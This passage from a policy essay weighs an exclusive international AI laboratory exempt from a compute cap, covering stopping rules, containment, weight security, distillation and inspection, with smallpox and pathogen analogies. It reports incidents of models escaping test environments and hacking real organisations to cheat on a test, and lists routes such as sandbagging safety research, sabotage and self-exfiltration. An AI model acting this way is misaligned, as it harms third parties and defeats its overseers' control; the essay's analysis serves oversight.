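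Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out in some detail how a centralised project could stop. She considers a case where the US government takes control of AGI development, without saying whether it should. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order and, in case the model had learned to manipulate people, would have no contact with it while on duty.

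Keeping the run halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. Staff might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. If nobody below the board resolved the problem, the board would decide whether to resume the run. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

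At planned checkpoints, the project would have to stop unless the board allowed it to continue. The board would vote

- before training began,
- after the main stage of training,
- before anyone in the project used the model, and
- before the model received access to more systems, data or computing power.

Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, as a model for appointing the board. If four of five votes were needed to continue, two doubtful members could stop the project. This is a good rule for a laboratory without rivals, because an unnecessary delay would harm it much less than it would harm a company.

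The staff would also have to report whenever the project's effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, grew by a certain factor. Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies' own policies called for new tests after increases ranging from twofold at OpenAI to sixfold at Google DeepMind. A laboratory going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would stop to test its models about ten times under OpenAI's rule and about four times under Google DeepMind's.

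All these measures work much better against a danger the leaders don't know about than against one they know about when they want to continue. The US president could order a halt, but somebody inside the data centre would have to carry it out, because the centre would have no outside connection and therefore no remote switch. If the board followed the nuclear model, the president would also choose its members, subject to the Senate's approval. The design therefore offers no quick way to stop a project that both the president and the board want to continue.

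Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project may accept some risk of catastrophe because it fears that adversaries will overtake it. An American project would still have foreign competitors even if it had no domestic ones. MAGIC would have no legal competitors in its member countries, but a rumour that a government was running a secret project could revive much of the fear of being overtaken.

Even a laboratory without rivals would be under pressure to build. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that it may be possible to build the models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. The pause might last for years, and member countries that had given up their own AI industries in return for cures would go on paying for a laboratory that wasn't building anything. Its managers would be tempted to relax the safety standard.

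Companies already revise their own standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) changed the company's thresholds for dangerous progress in automated AI research and in biological and chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the change to the weapons threshold worrying because the new version covers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some revisions are surely improvements, but a stopping rule does little to constrain a laboratory that can change it while deciding whether to stop.

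Someone outside the laboratory therefore needs the power to stop it. The inspectors who enforced the cap on everyone else would be the obvious choice, since they would already need ways to find and shut down large training runs. They would depend on the laboratory's staff for most of their evidence about the model, but they could at least act on a missed deadline or an unapproved increase in compute, since they could measure both themselves.

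### Could the model stay a tool?

Restricting what the laboratory builds would also make it safer. Much of the concern about loss of control involves agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. A powerful system that only answered questions would have fewer opportunities to cause harm by itself.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build such a system, which he calls "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes its two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each was. The other would use those theories to answer questions. If a chemist asked whether a new compound would damage the liver, the system would combine the predictions of all the plausible theories and give a probability.

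Developers usually train AI models to imitate people, please them or complete tasks. Bengio and colleagues fear that this can give the models goals of their own, so they propose Scientist AI, which would be rewarded in training only for explaining the world accurately. They also want to use it to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm and block it if the chance was too high.

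A model that only answers questions can easily become part of a system that acts. A researcher could ask it which experiment would be most informative, carry out the experiment, report the result and ask again. If a short program replaced the researcher, the program and the model together would be an agent. A laboratory with exclusive access to the model could forbid such programs and enforce the ban more easily than a company with millions of customers could. It would still have to find out whether a model this capable had acquired goals in training.

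Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million. It planned to start from openly available models, show that the method worked, and then look for support to build larger ones. Its initial budget was roughly a thousandth of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks a European frontier laboratory would need over three years. LawZero hasn't produced a system that competes with the leading companies' agents, which isn't surprising on that budget.

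The programme that Dalrymple designed for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, would allow agents but put a "gatekeeper" in front of them. AI models would help human experts write a mathematical description of the situation where an agent would work and a precise definition of harm, and the experts would check both. An AI would then search for a proof that the chance of harm stayed below an agreed limit, and a separate program would check the proof. Developers would adapt the agent until it could pass the gatekeeper, and would use it only for the task the proof covered.

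Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in clinical trials, among other areas. The proof might show, for instance, that an agent assigning doses had less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding a safe level. AI models have become much better at writing proofs since 2024, as OpenAI's mathematical results show, which makes that part of the plan look more realistic. Describing the world is now probably the harder part. A proof about a new drug is only as reliable as the equations for what the drug does in the body, and researchers run trials largely because they don't know those equations.

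Dalrymple's plan originally called for guaranteed limits on the chance of harm, but his 2024 revision also accepted estimates that provably approach the right answer only in the long run. He hoped to convince governments that the approach could succeed in under 15 years and would provide more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. It would be hard to persuade patients to accept a medical exception that delivered only a twentieth of the hoped-for benefits, even if it was the right choice.

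The gatekeeper also does little to answer the original objection, because each of its main parts starts from an already trained frontier model. It could make such a model safer to use but not safer to build. Scientist AI is more promising because it would change the training.

Either approach would give up some of the speed that makes current AI useful in science. Most of OpenAI's October results came from an agent working alone, and the Allen Institute is adopting agents for data analysis. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that Claude designed protein binders from scratch. These are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, and a specialist usually needs weeks or months for each target. If an agent's analysis takes 200 steps and a scientist needs five minutes to check and approve each one, the approvals will take nearly 17 hours.

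A laboratory without competitors could accept that delay. But scientists elsewhere would still have agents below the cap, and a weaker agent that works through the night may be more useful than a stronger system that waits for permission. So a reserved tool would be worth having mainly for work in which each answer is valuable by itself, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic.

### What a closed site can contain

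If the laboratory did build an agent, it could still keep it inside a closed site, where criminals couldn't use it and an accident might do less harm. Anthropic already has something similar on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has an internal model that appears stronger than its best public one and does not plan to release it. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

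Keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the danger that most concerns the objectors. In the August report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those acting in ways their developers would find clearly unacceptable, to be "unlikely" in external use "compared with internal usage". It expects external use to be smaller in volume and more conservative. Since Anthropic has so many customers, it presumably means only use that could lead to catastrophe, in which a model has extensive access to an important organisation's systems.

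Its list of the ways this could happen makes the ranking easier to understand. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, and six of them involve the developer's own work. A model could

- hold back its effort when helping with safety research,
- sabotage particular pieces of that research,
- hide weaknesses in computer code that a later model could exploit,
- corrupt the data used to train later models,
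- copy itself to outside computers, or
- keep running inside the company without permission.

The other two routes involve rival AI developers and major governments. Claude has no opportunity to take any of these routes when a customer asks it to summarise a contract, but it might when a researcher asks it to help train its successor.

An exclusive laboratory would use its models almost entirely internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and that rules written for public releases may miss the risks. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. An exclusive laboratory would keep a model internal for longer, perhaps for years.

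Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Part of its argument is that a model that meant to cause serious harm would probably have to try more than once, that some attempts would happen where the company was watching, that the company would notice at least one, and that it would then fix the problem. Each step is plausible, but if each were 90% likely, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

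Outside checks on this case have been limited so far. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed it, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the review relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. An exception to the cap should require a much deeper review than this before a laboratory trains any new model.

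### The incidents of 2026

Events that summer tested containment more directly. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company's systems. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, the models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to. CNAS calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

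Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic did not find a fourth case, from January, until August, because its first search had missed some of the records (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

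Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't discover its own incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which counts against the claim that the company would notice. But Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further incident as serious. That is fairly good evidence that such incidents are rare, though Claude did much of the reviewing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the models took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions targeted real people and organisations but failed,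 and AISI knows of no harm.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple of actions came from one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated how severe the activity would become. It had provided the internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured network can't explain this incident.

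These were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave while studying proteins. But Anthropic has also found milder problems elsewhere. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company considers these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal impact.

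In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own incidents and AISI's partly on poor operational security and partly on two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security would not correct the faults in the model. A medical agent with the same faults might falsify an analysis to finish its task.

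This gives supporters of an exclusive laboratory some encouragement. Warning signs appeared before the models did anything irreversible, and the people responsible could stop, investigate and tell others. MAGIC's computers would have no outside connection, so one wrong setting could not put a model on the internet. That physical gap is a real improvement on the software barriers that failed in July, though a thief could still carry the weights out of the building.

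Supervision would not be enough if the laboratory used the model to develop its successors. Even without an internet connection, a model can hold back effort, hide a weakness in code or corrupt training data. Mowshowitz adds that the harm needn't be deliberate. He thinks OpenAI's models damaged the company's training process largely as a side effect of what they were trying to do. If staff relied on a model for the research behind the next safety case, its mistakes or sabotage could lead the board to approve a dangerous successor.

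The laboratory could avoid much of this by confining the model to medicine and leaving AI research to people and weaker systems. Hastings-Woodhouse would at least have the board set strict limits on what a model may do in AI research. Keeping the model out of that research would slow progress on safety, so the laboratory would have to wait longer before it could justify building anything stronger.

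## How could the reserved capability spread?

A model's abilities could spread outside the laboratory even if the laboratory used it only for medicine and never lost control of it. A thief might copy the weights, a user might train another model on its answers, or a scientist might go home knowing how the laboratory built it. People outside would then have much of what the cap was meant to withhold, while the cap was still law.

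### Stealing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring around it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

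| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keeping weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
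| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights |

An exclusive laboratory would probably need SL5 security. A model stolen from a company loses much of its value when a competitor releases something similar a few months later, but nobody could legally release a competitor to the laboratory's model. Intelligence agencies would therefore have good reason to make stealing it a top priority.

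RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The first detailed requirements, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and AI companies seem to be well below that level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections against attackers other than states. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now describes its weights as highly protected against "most attackers", but the company won't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, guessed in her talk *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Both estimates are informal, but neither gives reason to think that companies could keep out the attackers an exclusive laboratory would attract.

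Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. The company says it can't commit to this unilaterally. It also suggests that developers bound by the same safety rules needn't treat one another as threats. An exclusive laboratory couldn't safely assume this about its member countries. A member that stole the weights would have an above-cap model without a training run that inspectors could find.

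MAGIC's isolation from the internet would help considerably, since RAND doubts that anyone using standard products and practices can defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. But isolation is inconvenient, and in May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible for it within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though without the matching physical security. A laboratory without competitors could accept slower work more easily.

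A host that answers questions from hospitals can't be fully isolated, so the wide access that would preserve the benefits for patients also makes the model's weights easier to steal. A hardware limit on outgoing data could reduce this conflict. If 10,000 scientists each received ten answers on 250 working days a year, and each answer took up four kilobytes, or about 650 words, the answers would total 100 gigabytes a year. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. With outgoing data capped at 100 gigabytes a year, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about ten years to smuggle out one terabyte.

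Some of RAND's experts considered limits on connection speed extremely useful, while others thought they would fail or badly hamper legitimate work. Scientists who need large files would need a faster connection. The limits also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying data out on a disk.

Someone can also misuse a model without taking its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. If an exception admits thousands of outside scientists, its security will depend partly on their employers' contractors.

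### Training on the answers

Distillation means training a smaller model, the "student", on the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". A strong teacher can produce millions of clear worked examples on the questions the student finds difficult, so the student learns more from the same amount of computation than it would from whatever people happened to write, mistakes included. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in ways like this. With a tenfold saving, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP might match an ordinary model trained with 10^25.

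Some developers already try to copy the capabilities of other companies' models by training their own on the outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It warns that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread the danger further.

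Vetting would make this much harder, since a host that checks every user is unlikely to admit 24,000 fake users. At ten answers per working day, one scientist would need 6,400 years to collect 16 million. But a government that ordered 1,000 of its scientists to hand over the model's answers would get 2.5 million a year, and a thief who copied a year of logs for all 10,000 scientists would get 25 million. A developer who wanted only one skill, such as designing proteins, might need far fewer answers.

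If the laboratory released only finished results, outsiders would have much less to train on. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October are a tiny amount of training data, although they could still help a student learn mathematics.

Aguirre would close the loophole by counting the teacher's training compute as part of the student's. Suppose a reserved model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a company uses its answers to train a student with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's own training uses half of a 10^24 FLOP limit, but its total under Aguirre's rule would be about 100 times the limit.

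The rule traces computation back through any earlier models and stops where a person has significantly changed the input. This stopping point is needed because otherwise, once a reserved model's proofs were on the public web, any new model trained on the web would have that model's compute counted towards its own and would break the cap. But a dishonest company could pay people to edit a reserved model's answers and claim that the changes were significant, a term Aguirre does not define.

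An inspector would also struggle to find out where the training data came from. The inspector could estimate how much computing a company did from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but could not tell from this who wrote the text. Repeating part of the training could confirm that the company used the data it declared, and the inspector could search that data for passages that also appear in the host's logs. This would catch direct copying, but a company could have another model rephrase every answer first. The host could watermark its text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, but rephrasing can remove the pattern, and a chemical formula has little room for one. A model that performed surprisingly well for its compute would be suspicious, but its developer might have found a better algorithm.

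The counting rule would therefore work mainly when a whistleblower or a leaked document revealed the teacher. It would still deter large companies, whose many employees might talk, but a small secret group would have less to fear.

The rule would also restrict some useful medical tools. A small program that predicts whether a molecule will damage the liver might be very useful to hospitals and drug companies. But if the laboratory trained it on a reserved model's predictions, it would count as an above-cap model and nobody outside the laboratory could run it. A sensible version of the rule would let inspectors approve programs trained this way if they could do only one narrow task.

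### Methods that leave with people

A leaked training method may be more dangerous than a leaked model, because it can improve every later model. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that even a technique MAGIC developed to make models safer could make the largest outside models much stronger.

A short calculation shows how this would weaken a cap. If a method makes training ten times as efficient, a developer who stays at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP gets what used to require

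10^24 × 10 = 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators would have to lower the limit to 10^23 to keep out the same abilities. Sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to reach the old limit but only ten weeks to reach the new one, which means many more people could break the new limit.

Algorithms also improve without an exclusive laboratory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, cites evidence of roughly the same threefold yearly gain as Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. If outside researchers kept up this pace, a leak from the laboratory would bring forward advances that were probably coming anyway. But the MIRI draft treaty would restrict research into training methods everywhere else. The laboratory might then be the main source of new methods, and its leaks would do far more damage.

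Using more compute to run a model, for example by having it try a problem many times, can make up for less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute can usually offset a roughly 100-fold cut in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore match one trained with 10^26 on suitable tasks, though each answer would be expensive. A cap on training alone wouldn't prevent this, which is one reason to limit running speed as well, as both Aguirre and Miotti's group propose.

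Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A laboratory can keep the weights, which are a huge file, on a few computers, but a method may exist in code, meeting notes and the memories of everyone who uses it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They considered spying through people highly feasible for every class of attacker.

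The main defence is compartmentalisation, MAGIC's rule that each person knows only part of the work. At the two highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would make a scientific institution a miserable place to work and make it harder for staff to notice one another's mistakes. Scientists who leave would still remember the ideas they had learned.

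Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would help only with models that have already been trained.

### Results that look harmless

Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how MAGIC would check each scientific result before releasing it. Biologists would have to consider what a hostile reader could do with the result. AI researchers would have to check that the result didn't reveal how the model worked, and a security team would have to search large data files for hidden content, such as pieces of the model's weights.

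Biology is often the hardest case because the same knowledge can be used to help or harm people. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with their drug-design software, which normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. When they changed it to favour toxicity, it generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, and designing a molecule is only one step towards a weapon. But the experiment raises a problem for a laboratory with exclusive access to a reserved model, because predicting toxicity is one of the best medical uses for such a model.

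Reviewers may not be able to recognize dangerous research from its purpose. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations by making the animals infertile reported that they had accidentally created a virus that killed many mice, including some vaccinated ones. A reviewer who saw only the aim would probably have approved the project as pest control.

Two results that are each harmless can also be dangerous together. If the laboratory released 722 biological findings at once, as OpenAI did in mathematics, reviewers would have about 260,000 pairs to consider, even before comparing the findings with earlier research. An AI system could search the pairs for worrying combinations, but the reviewers would then depend on how well it identified them.

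Automatic checks can also fail for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on certain contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. An exclusive laboratory should regularly submit test results that its filters ought to block, so that it would notice a failure like this within days.

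OpenAI could withdraw its three faulty manuscripts a day after publication because reading a wrong proof harms nobody. But withdrawing instructions for making a virus more contagious wouldn't help once people had read them, so a laboratory should delay publishing doubtful biological results, even though some of the delays will prove unnecessary.

The laboratory can reduce the risk by choosing how it releases results. If a drug company asks about one molecule, the laboratory can tell it whether that molecule seems toxic without publishing predictions for a million others. It could probably release most drug candidates this way after a fairly simple check. Large datasets, general design tools and anything involving pathogens need a much slower check.

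### A permitted site as cover

A country with permission to run a large AI site has an innocent explanation for owning thousands of chips and employing people who know how to use them. It could secretly train a forbidden model there, much as a country might use a civil nuclear programme as cover for building a weapon.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check such a site. They would first count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The operator would keep a record of what every chip did, and inspectors would verify samples of that record. The site would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

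The records would need to be very accurate under a low cap. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of that, the missing 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train three models at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the computation. Under a cap of 10^27, the whole site would need about three years to train one forbidden model, so the records could be much less precise.

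Inspectors could check the records by repeating part of a declared job on computers both sides trusted and comparing the results. They could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of this device in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

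A site that only answers questions is easier to check, because chips exchange far less data when answering in text than when many of them train a model together. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The site could then serve scientists but couldn't efficiently train a large model. In October, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Inspectors could use something similar to confirm that a host was running the model they had approved.

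These methods work less well at a laboratory that has permission to train above the cap. At an ordinary site, inspectors need only show that no large training run took place. At the laboratory, they would have to tell an approved run from a forbidden one of about the same size. They could prove that the staff ran the declared code by repeating part of the training, but they would still have to read the code and data to decide whether the model was really a medical one. Reading them would reveal the methods that the laboratory most wanted to keep secret.

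The laboratory should therefore train models in one building and answer outsiders' questions from another that has a slow connection. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few large training runs, each approved in advance.

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe still needed years of development when they wrote, but they are optimistic because more intrusive visits by inspectors can often make up for missing technology. They also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which would help against several of the other dangers too.

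### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as limits get lower. Known chips are easier to watch because inspectors can monitor each one individually, and new chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

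Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The survey covered only large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip isn't always enough to locate it. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

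According to one analysis, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Detection depends largely on recognising cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The table combines this assessment with the time each site would need to reach two proposed compute caps if its chips ran at full speed. A real training run would take longer because chips rarely do.

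| Hidden site | What a satellite might see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 16 weeks | About 300 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 11 days | About 30 years |
| 10,000 H100s (about 10 megawatts) | Unusually large cooling equipment | 27 hours | About 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large facility that is difficult to hide | Under 3 hours | 16 weeks |

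Under a cap of 10^27, most sites that could break the rule within a few months are visible to satellites. Under a cap of 10^24, the chips needed would fit in a container in a car park. If a leaked method made training ten times as efficient, a site with 100 chips could do what previously required 1,000.

The table also applies only if nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Developers can also increasingly train one model across several sites, so a country could split a large project among many ordinary-looking buildings. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centres.

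An exception for an exclusive laboratory would help limit the spread only if it persuaded owners to declare chips that they would otherwise have hidden. Supporters could point out that the laboratory would gather chips at a known site, but the MIRI draft would gather them at monitored sites without creating a laboratory, and operators could use them there to run permitted models. A government might declare hidden chips in return for a share of the laboratory's medicines, though the governments most determined to cheat would be the least likely to accept.

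The exception also complicates enforcement. If nobody may train above the cap, any sign of a very large training run is evidence of a violation. If one laboratory may do so at one site, such signs are still evidence of a violation anywhere else, so inspectors lose little. But if ten laboratories have permission, or the rule has a long list of exemptions, a suspicious shipment of chips or a group of experts moving to a new city may have a legitimate explanation. An exception would therefore be much easier to police if it covered training at a single site and let everyone else apply to use the model from outside.

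## What do other reserved technologies show?

Governments have often let a few approved people keep something dangerous for research or medicine. Four such exceptions have lasted more than twenty years, which is long enough for their faults to appear. They cover smallpox virus, other dangerous pathogens in American laboratories, highly enriched uranium, and civil nuclear energy.

### Smallpox virus

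In 1967 smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed 2 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) then led a vaccination campaign that wiped it out, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But laboratories still had the virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 stored it in 1975.

In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory at Birmingham University's medical school infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked one floor above. She died that September. Her mother also caught the disease but survived, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had travelled through the ventilation ducts. But Mortimer (2018), reviewing Mark Pallen's history of the outbreak, reports that a close observer later suggested Parker had probably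 gone into one of the laboratories. The virus had already escaped from the same laboratory in 1966, and a 1973 escape from a London laboratory led to two deaths. Mortimer describes the Birmingham group as small and underfunded, with a doubtful reason for keeping the virus.

By 1984 only two laboratories officially held variola virus, which causes smallpox. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other was in Moscow until its collection moved to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) describes how the two get permission to use the virus. They submit each project to WHO, whose advisory committee debates it, and WHO either refuses or gives permission for a defined purpose and period. Other laboratories may hold pieces of the virus's DNA, but no more than 20% of the genome.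 Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from DNA.

This research contributed to better diagnostic tests, safer vaccines and tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved for smallpox. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, so the drug has so far been useful mostly as insurance against an outbreak. European regulators have also approved it for mpox, a related disease, but in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, patients' lesions healed no faster with it than with a placebo.

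The exception was supposed to end by June 1999, the deadline WHO's governing assembly set in 1996 for the repositories to destroy their stocks. That left scientists three years to finish essential work. In 1999 the assembly let the repositories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and since then it has set dates only for reviews. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, with another review planned for 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

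The delay in destroying the smallpox stocks wasn't obviously a mistake, since the first smallpox drug arrived nineteen years after the original deadline. In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) argued for keeping the virus because scientists were only beginning to understand how it alters the immune response, and because somebody could now recreate it. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* made the opposite case that year, on the grounds that the approved research was largely complete and that hostile states could use the stocks to justify their own weapons. Any new case would also have to be deliberate if the official stocks were gone.

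That last argument depends on knowing where all the virus is, and a discovery in 2014 showed that people didn't. On 1 July a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing a cold room near Washington found 12 cardboard boxes containing 327 vials from between about 1946 and 1964. Six were labelled as smallpox or its milder form. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that all six held live virus, while Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, put the number at two. CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions* reports that an independent panel could not establish who had left the vials there. The FDA's own review (FDA, 2016) found that the agency had never made a complete inventory of its laboratories, either when WHO gathered the stocks in the 1980s or when stricter American rules began in 2003. The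 agency has since made one, and now requires departing scientists to destroy or hand over their samples.

WHO is supposed to inspect both smallpox repositories every two years. But WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. The United States left WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026) but still admitted WHO inspectors that April. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing at the Atlanta site that needed immediate correction.

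### Pathogens under the select agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier by pretending that his home was a laboratory. No law prohibited him from having them, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Congress responded with a 1996 law that led to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents. Anyone who shipped or received one had to register, but a laboratory that only kept an old sample in its freezer did not have to.

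In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Investigators asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete because the law had covered only transfers. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), which followed a seven-year investigation, concluded that the spores came from a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, and that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies review noted that the link between the letters and the flask was hard to quantify.

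Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories now have to register the agents they possess as well as those they transfer, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law bars several groups from access, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. These checks might have stopped someone like Harris, but they would probably have passed a long-serving Army scientist. For the most dangerous agents, employers must therefore also judge whether a person is suitable and keep monitoring them, partly through reports from colleagues. This is more likely to catch someone who changes after being hired.

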